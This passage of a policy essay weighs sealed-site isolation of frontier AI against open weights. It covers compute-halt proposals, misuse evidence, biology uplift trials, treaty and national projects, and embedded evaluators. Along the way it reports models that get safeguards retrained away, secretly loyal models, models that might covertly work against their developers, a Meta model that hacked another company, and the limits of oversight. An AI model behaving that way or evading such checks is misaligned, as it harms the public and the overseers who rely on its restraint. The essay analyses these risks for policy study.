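Scher and colleagues, who work with Barnett at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a different binding limit, which would stop anyone from training more capable models, so there would be nothing new to isolate. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

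To enforce the limit, governments would locate the world's AI chips and require owners to keep any large group of them in monitored facilities. A group would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if necessary the coalition would disrupt their projects.

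The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise soon make the compute limit ineffective. The compute needed to match the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example would fall below 10²⁴ operations in less than six years at the threefold rate, and in about a year and a half at the sixtyfold rate. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban could be narrow. They also think it could be verified, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

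Scher and colleagues set a limit strict enough to misclassify many models. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 both took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so a developer could not train a similar model from scratch, though anyone could still download the originals. The researchers accept this because nobody knows how much compute would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

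If the halt worked, there would be no dangerous model for a thief to steal or a competitor to match. But society would give up any medicines and discoveries a sealed site might have produced, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only once certain conditions were met, such as years of success in making AI systems behave as intended. They concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. A company, though, could isolate its next model without anyone else's agreement.

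A government might therefore plan to isolate a model first and use the months to negotiate a halt. But MIRI's agreement lets people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues do not consider them catastrophically dangerous. If the isolated model were that dangerous, the negotiators would have to control who runs a model as well as who trains one, which is the problem Barnett described.

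## Risks of distributing capable models widely

Public models improve each year even if the most capable ones are confined to restricted data centres. If public models trail the best ones by several months, much of what a confined model can do this winter will be publicly available by next winter. Critics can therefore object that confinement guards a few very dangerous models while slightly weaker ones spread to hundreds of millions of people. How serious this is depends a good deal on the form in which people receive the weaker models.

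### Hosted services, personal devices and open weights

Most people use AI models through a hosted service such as ChatGPT, where the weights stay in a data centre. A developer can also install a model on the user's phone or laptop, where it works offline. Although the device then holds the weights, the developer may encrypt them so that the user can run the model but not copy or change it. A developer that releases the weights openly gives up this control.

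A single model can fit more than one of these descriptions. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is an open-weight model for personal computers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), it would normally need about 55 GB of memory, but Meta's engineers shrank it to under 20 GB so it could run on a computer with one consumer graphics card. A household with a 100 Mbit/s connection could download 20 GB in less than half an hour. Many companies also rent out open-weight models on their own servers, where they can monitor their customers, but a customer they ban can download the model instead.

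| | Hosted service | Encrypted model on a user's device | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The operator can screen every request and compare accounts | Little or none, unless the device reports back | None, unless the user rents the model from a host |
| Withdrawal | Possible within hours, for everyone | Possible only on devices that still obey the developer | Impossible once people have copies |
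| Repair of faults | One change reaches every user | Reaches devices that install the update | Reaches only people who choose the new version |
| Removal of safeguards | The user has to get past them while the operator watches | The owner can try in private, for as long as it takes | Anyone with the skill can retrain the model |

In June 2026, Anthropic blocked every customer from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the American government limited foreign nationals' access, DW reports. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use. The government let Fable return about three weeks later, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so no government could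 have cut off access to an open-weight model in this way.

Safeguards are also much easier to fix on a hosted service. When Fable 5 launched, its filters redirected requests about some advanced biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its system card for the two models, a technical report from June 2026, Anthropic says it favoured broad filters so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. Making them precise is difficult because harmful research can look like ordinary medicine. In a later post on these filters, Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The developer of a hosted model can adjust a filter when chemists complain, but a developer who publishes weights has to get the safeguards right before release.

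Even good safeguards may not last on an open model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. Hedlin (2026) also says in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove safeguards easily. By contrast, in September Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a very serious way past the safeguards) for its hosted Fable 5.1. Somebody may still find one, but Anthropic could then respond.

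Monitoring is useful but incomplete. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five involved biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons, and that Anthropic banned the accounts. The scientists involved had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that Anthropic was unsure what they were trying to do.

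Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge study that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including weapons engineering. If a group divides a project among five services, each company may see only a part that looks harmless.

### A million small chances

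In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for terrorists to cause a catastrophe, and that open weights increase the risk. They want governments to keep advanced chips and weights away from terrorists, much as governments have tried to do with uranium.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people with a model might matter so much. Call anyone who can run a capable model without supervision a holder. Suppose each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through malice or carelessness, and that this chance doesn't depend on what other holders do. With *N* holders:

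chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − 0.999999ᴺ

| Holders | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

A million holders would cause one catastrophe a year on average. The chance of at least one in any given year would be 63 per cent rather than 100, because some years would have two or more and others none.

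The one-in-a-million figure is made up, and the answer depends heavily on it. At one in a billion, a million holders would pose a yearly risk of only 0.1 per cent. It is hard to learn from experience which figure is closer to the truth, because at either rate 100,000 people could hold a model for a year and probably nothing terrible would happen. The rate would also change as the everyday tier improved. If it started at one in a billion and rose tenfold each year, it would reach one in a million after three years.

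The assumption of independence is doubtful, because whether a model can help anyone cause a catastrophe depends partly on the model, which all holders share. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the model is useless for this purpose, and a 1 per cent chance that it gives each holder a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The average yearly chance per holder is still one in a million, and a thousand holders still pose a yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent. But a million holders pose a risk of about 1 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent that independence would imply, because the model is probably harmless however many people have it.

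That is a good reason not to take the 63 per cent literally, but it is less reassuring over a longer period, because developers keep publishing stronger models. If each of 20 successive models had an independent 1 per cent chance of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one was would be about 18 per cent.

Holders of capable models also learn from one another, which can raise everyone's chance of success. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had carried out largely autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated use the same approach, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

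Holders also differ in their ability and inclination to do harm. Suppose that 100 of the million each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest have none. The total risk is still about 63 per cent, so unequal ability alone hardly changes it, but the value of restricting access now depends on who the 100 are. If they are amateurs who could do nothing without a public model, keeping it from them removes nearly all the danger. A restriction does much less to reduce the risk if they are government scientists who could steal a model or build their own, and it mostly affects the 999,900 holders who pose no danger.

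It therefore matters whether AI mainly helps amateurs or experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that it could help both. Agents can now run some biological design software by themselves, so more people can use it, and experts can test far more designs.

The arithmetic also leaves out improvements in defence. Suppose a million holders together pose a yearly risk of 1 per cent. If nothing changed, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be about 39 per cent. If better defences halved the risk every year, the chance of one ever happening would be about 2 per cent. But if better models doubled the risk each year while defences halved it, the yearly risk would stay at 1 per cent.

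Governments have started to strengthen some of these defences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. These rules apply whichever AI model a customer has used, so they could also reduce the danger from open weights. In cybersecurity, attackers are adapting quickly, and Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it.

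### Cybercrime with everyday models

Almost all the misuse in Anthropic's report involved the company's less capable models, which shows that criminals could already do a lot with them. The only case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class was an attempt at distillation. There was only one such case partly because Fable had been on sale only since June and had stricter filters, so the low count doesn't show that criminals had no use for stronger models.

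In one case, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker used a victim's stolen access key to run Claude for roughly three weeks and attack other organisations. Anthropic concludes that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

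None of these crimes came close to a catastrophe, and criminals who want money usually don't want to cause one. The crimes are better evidence that AI reduces the skill an attacker needs than that anyone who has a model will use it to kill people. We know about them only because Anthropic hosts the models. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have been there to notice.

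### Novices in a laboratory

The best experiment on whether AI helps amateurs with dangerous biology took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. The experiment used a harmless virus.

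The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This was surprising because some models were already beating specialists in written tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's co-authors.

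The trial does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, and got further through most procedures. Combining the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI slightly hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

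Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. That fits a common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get from watching and doing. If a lack of this knowledge were the main obstacle, improving written advice might not help novices much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and chats, casts some doubt on this. It looked at one task in which people had to choose the right materials before doing the practical work. The original results suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded. But only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41 per cent. Many of the others had received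 bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes.

Scientists at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that did this analysis with RAND, also regard inexperience as a weak safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on it too heavily.

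Greater success in the laboratory would not produce a proportional rise in catastrophes, because an attacker also needs a motive, money and a way to avoid being caught. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a repeat of the wet-lab trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood. These are only judgements, but a doubling would be serious if the original risk was already uncomfortably high.

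### Experts with Mythos 5

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 considers whether the model, without safeguards, could help a well-resourced team develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's formal danger threshold, which requires a model to replace scarce world-class expertise, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

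The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. Independent graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

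The model did less well in a test closer to an actual attack. Five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model tended to propose overcomplicated designs and occasionally made errors that would have ruined the work if unnoticed. Both exercises were very small and tested plans on paper rather than work in a laboratory.

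Anthropic's conclusion is compatible with the biology trial's result. An expert can recognise a bad suggestion and ask for a better one, whereas a novice may spend a week following it. A model could therefore be very useful to a state laboratory but barely help an undergraduate.

Neither source establishes what current models can do. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. Anthropic tested a newer model, but its exercises cannot show whether a team would succeed with real materials, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner,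 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra included a Sequitur Research test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of novices in a real laboratory with 2026 models, which would be the most useful next experiment.

The tests of Mythos 5 without safeguards may be the more relevant evidence on the risks of open weights. Anthropic keeps most users from accessing that version, but anyone able to remove the safeguards from an equally capable open-weight model could use similar capabilities. If open-weight models stay only as far behind closed models as they are now, one that capable may be released soon.

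### Defenders without frontier access

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an influential early case for openness, the researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) argued that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that society would be safer if its security and biology experts could all use them fully. Restricting the best models to a few companies would leave everyone else dependent on those companies for protection.

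The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports his view. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that, according to Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. If one of the best-known companies in AI lacked access when it needed it, a small hospital would probably fare worse.

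Programmes that give vetted organisations access to restricted models could help, but only if defenders enrol before an attack starts, because a company can't spend weeks applying while somebody is copying its files. The example also suggests that defenders can do useful work with models below the frontier, so it is a stronger argument for giving them good models for everyday use than for publishing the weights of the best ones.

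Whether wide access favours defenders overall depends on the type of attack. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and quickly repair it for all its customers, but a health service cannot immunise everyone against a new virus as quickly, even if it has the same model as the attacker. The argument that wide access helps defenders is therefore much stronger for models that are good at finding software flaws than for models that are good at designing pathogens.

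### More people looking for faults

Howard also expected broad participation to bring in more kinds of expertise, as it has in open-source software. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that everybody can see the faults in open models, which also allows people to fix them. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments without asking its developer. With a hosted model, they can usually see only the answers, and the developer can change the model during their work.

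Publishing weights can improve the safety of models that honest people use, but the comparison with open-source software has a limit. The owner of a web server wants its flaws repaired because they let criminals in. When researchers find that a model will help with a dangerous task, people who want that help have no reason to install a safer version, so the copies that criminals hold do not become any safer.

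Researchers could get some of the same benefit by studying weaker open models, or by visiting a secure site to examine stronger ones. Studying weaker models would not reveal problems that appear only in the strongest models. Site visits would let the site's owners choose who came, so an outside body would need to allocate some of the places.

### Cheaper models that nobody can switch off

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to use because any company with suitable servers can offer them, and competition keeps prices down. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Businesses can also adapt these models to their own work and keep confidential data on their own machines.

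People who run their own copy of a model also don't have to worry about suddenly losing access, as Fable 5's customers did in June. But their access is fully dependable only because nobody can withdraw the model, and that is dangerous in an emergency.

Isolating only the most capable models would preserve most of these benefits for now, since businesses tend to choose open models for price and flexibility. But once open models reach a level that officials would isolate, a government that banned their publication would deprive businesses of cheaper upgrades, and foreign developers might publish similar models anyway.

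### Who gains power from restriction

Howard worried mainly that restricting powerful models would concentrate power. People with full access can modify a model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, while everyone else gets a limited service. He expected licensing to protect established companies from new competitors. He also thought people who wanted power would try to join the organisations that held the models, or steal from them.

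Meta made a similar argument in August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay describing concentration of control as the biggest risk from AI. He warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A month earlier he had called for "putting the power of tech into more people's hands, not fewer", as quoted in Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026).

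Both sides have money at stake. Meta had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that openness may have been a way to regain momentum. Anthropic, which has warned about the hacking ability of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, sells access to closed models. Chan and Ortutay (2026) also point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. These circumstances don't make either argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to people who don't sell models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, for example, told MIT Technology Review that preventing a concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models.

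Open weights only partly reduce this danger. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, a larger closed model whose weights it had declined to release earlier in the year, citing safety concerns. People who download Glimmer depend less on Meta's servers, but Meta still has the stronger model. Even if Meta published everything, a company with a million chips could run far more copies than someone with one graphics card. Preventing abuse by the few who hold the strongest models and the most chips would require separate safeguards.

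Howard would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it. He would hold users responsible for harm and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. Protecting laboratories is sensible whatever the policy on open weights. Liability may deter a careless company, but not a terrorist who expects to die. Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so regulation that begins when a product reaches customers would come too late for some dangers.

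The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that government restrictions currently pose a greater risk than open models. That may well be true of today's weaker models, which offer many benefits and probably add little catastrophic risk. It is harder to defend as a general rule, because a government can repeal a bad restriction but cannot recall a model that turns out to be catastrophic.

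### Publishing later, after independent tests

Some proposals would keep open weights but control when developers publish them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American companies commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, they would get protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. Hedlin similarly wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, since most of the capable ones are now Chinese.

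Delaying a model's publication would let the developer offer it as a hosted service first and learn how people misuse it. If six months of monitoring revealed a serious problem, the developer could still decide not to publish the model. Monitoring would work much better for common kinds of misuse than for a rare catastrophe, which might not occur among the first hundred million users.

Because users can remove a model's refusals, evaluators would also need to retrain the model as a determined attacker might, give it good tools, and measure what it could then do. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge is safer to publish than one that has learned not to share it. Someone could still teach it that knowledge later, but would first have to find the right material and pay for the training. Evaluators would also have to allow for tools that didn't exist yet, because people could still be running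 the same weights ten years later.

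## Who would run the sealed sites, and the dangers of concentration

Howard's worry about concentrated power applies especially to sealed sites. Premise 6, that isolation creates no greater danger of its own, therefore depends a good deal on who runs the sites and who can check on them. The main proposals range from a treaty organisation open to every country to a project run by a single country.

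### The Island and MAGIC

Ian Hogarth described a proposal called the Island in the Financial Times in April 2023. He was worried about "God-like AI", his term for a computer that could learn without supervision and transform the world around it. Under the proposal, experts would try to build it only in an air-gapped facility with the best security available, and governments would make every other attempt illegal. Companies could sell the result "off-island" once it was provably safe. Regulators would treat less ambitious AI much as they treat new drugs.

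Hogarth called this a thought experiment and did not say in detail who would be in charge. He pointed to Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of governments running research together without a profit motive. Cern is a good precedent for sharing costs, but it is a weaker one for preventing a member from seizing control, because its members have little reason to seize a particle collider. His condition for release is also hard to apply, because nobody has defined "safe" precisely enough to prove that such a system meets the definition. Either no system would ever leave the Island, or somebody there would have to judge whether it was safe.

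Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution based on a similar idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be a treaty body, perhaps championed at first by the United States and China but open to all countries, and it alone could develop advanced AI. Its members would ban anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same limit MIRI's researchers later chose. Cloud companies would block larger runs, and members would refuse to export AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

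MAGIC's scientists would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Staff could release results after verifying that they posed no safety risk. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which all members would share. General-purpose systems would come later.

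Even safety research would need vetting before it went to scientists in member countries. For instance, a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models more dangerous if it leaked. The precaution is sensible, but it would stop many of the members' scientists from reading work their governments were paying for.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that open membership conflicts with security. They suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a small, carefully chosen staff did the research. A country would then give up its own frontier models in return for a share of whatever that staff decided to release. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the proposal.

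### Army bases and a national project

In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a May 2024 interview with Nathan Gardels in Noema magazine, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said he suspected that the United States and China would each end up with a few extremely powerful computers capable of inventing things by themselves. These computers would sit on army bases, surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns, while many weaker systems remained widely available.

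Schmidt was making a forecast, though he said the arrangement made sense to him. He did not say who would command the computers, but the head of government would presumably control a machine on an army base. He wanted to limit the spread of the most powerful systems but did not propose a general ban on building them elsewhere. He expected these computers' capabilities to exceed what a government would give its own citizens "without permission", which implies that officials would decide when results could leave.

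In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI examined how the American government could run such a site. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data centre builders. They think the first country to control superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at every task, could gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. They want the United States to be that country.

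They ask whether the government should nationalise AI companies or hire them as contractors, a choice that would affect how much private development could continue. They want the project to work with American intelligence to disrupt similar projects by adversaries abroad. They also want an economic "offramp", a way for the project's capabilities to reach ordinary Americans eventually without compromising national security. National security officials would presumably decide when that could happen.

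### A few people with the strongest models

Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed the help of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and clerks who can refuse to process orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work. It describes three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helped to build. Or a small group could have sole access to a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and persuasion.

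A sealed site is designed to create the last of these conditions. It could also make a secret loyalty harder to find, since few outsiders could test the model.

The best reply is that law and institutional design can limit what the people at the site may do. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against using AI to help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. For example, a legislature and a supreme court could each have their own staff at the site, with the right to see every task the model receives. Harris and Harris want mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked.

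The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the two-person rules apply only to the people who carry out the order. Nuclear weapons also require very few decisions, whereas a sealed model might receive thousands of tasks a day. A task that served a coup could look like routine work on police staffing or military logistics.

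Requiring several people to agree helps only if they are independent. Suppose each of three officials has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to misuse the model. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 27 per cent. If all three must agree and they decide independently, the chance that all are willing is 0.1 per cent. But if a president chose all three for their loyalty, that chance could be close to the chance that the president is willing. Sharing control among countries should make the officials more independent, since a Chinese and an American official are unlikely to support the same coup.

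The best argument for MAGIC over a national project is that a faction would be less likely to capture it. But because MAGIC would have a monopoly, if a faction did capture it, no other country would have a comparable model with which to resist. With several national projects, a seizure of power in one country is more likely, but it might not spread to others.

Isolation would do more harm than good only if it made operators much more dangerous. In the earlier example with 100 units of catastrophic risk, isolation removed 62 units and left misuse by operators at 10, so that misuse would have to rise to 72 units, more than seven times as much, to cancel the benefit. For someone who gives more weight to the risks from trusted outputs and powerful operators, isolation removed only about 28 units and misuse by operators started at 25, so it would have to rise only a little more than twofold. A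 permanent state monopoly on the strongest models could plausibly cause an increase that large.

Some of this danger already exists, because AI companies keep their newest models to themselves for months and are run by unelected executives. Isolation would make that advantage last longer, and most of these proposals would move it from companies to governments, which also control armed forces.

### Models that only insiders see

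Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could rely on its best models internally without outsiders knowing what the models could do or were doing. The company might let them speed up its own research until nobody could follow the results, or quietly gain an enormous economic advantage. Outsiders would normally know just as little about a sealed site, where AI research could also continue.

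Internal use can reveal dangers that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that the company had given to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so the company suspended access and designed new tests. OpenAI acted as a careful developer should, but the public knows about the episode because OpenAI chose to publish it.

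Outsiders can also misjudge how fast a developer is progressing. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR's team disagreed about some details, and Anthropic's redactions prevented more precise estimates. Still, a government deciding how urgently to act would want to know how fast the company was progressing, and could hardly have learned this from its products.

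Inspection is the obvious remedy, and AI companies have begun to try it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He said they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models (pledge quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

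Anthropic has come fairly close to keeping its promise. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

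Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published because they feared revealing trade secrets.

OpenAI has done less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, which are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unreleased models. But each has a fairly narrow assignment:

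- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot tell the public what it finds about models that only OpenAI uses.
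- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These details come largely from Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Zvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Such checks were a central part of what Amodei had promised and Altman had endorsed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the team's members and chooses which employees they may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Zvi, who is more sympathetic to the programme, reaches much the same conclusion about access.

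Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from employees' mistakes, but it would also stop Apollo from publishing a true claim that nobody else could prove.

Employees may also keep quiet for fear of dismissal. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make their colleagues more reluctant to talk to an inspector.

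SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has few staff, it has social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point seems right, and it makes METR unlike a bank supervisor, which a bank cannot ask to leave. But METR has been willing to embarrass Anthropic. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that part of a February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Evaluators like METR can warn the public but have no power to make a company stop.

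Money can make evaluators less independent too. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, already has a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with an AI company should inspect it.

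Even independent inspectors would struggle with the amount of material. Six people, each reading one message a minute, would need almost five working weeks to read the agents' 70,000 messages from the Hugging Face incident. The investigators gave much of this work to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Evaluators also cannot be sure that a model will behave outside a test as it does in one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings.

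A sealed site would make some of this easier. Inspectors would know which machines to look at, and the operators could keep a complete record of everything that went in or out. But the inspectors would need a body to report to and legal powers that METR lacks, such as the right to interview any employee in private and to halt the work. At a military site, they would probably also need security clearances, and the public might learn only that they had found a problem, not what it was. Harris and Harris released their own report with passages blacked out, including part of a description of what they want the AI to be able to do. Most voters could not read such passages, although a legislative committee could.

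### Sites as targets

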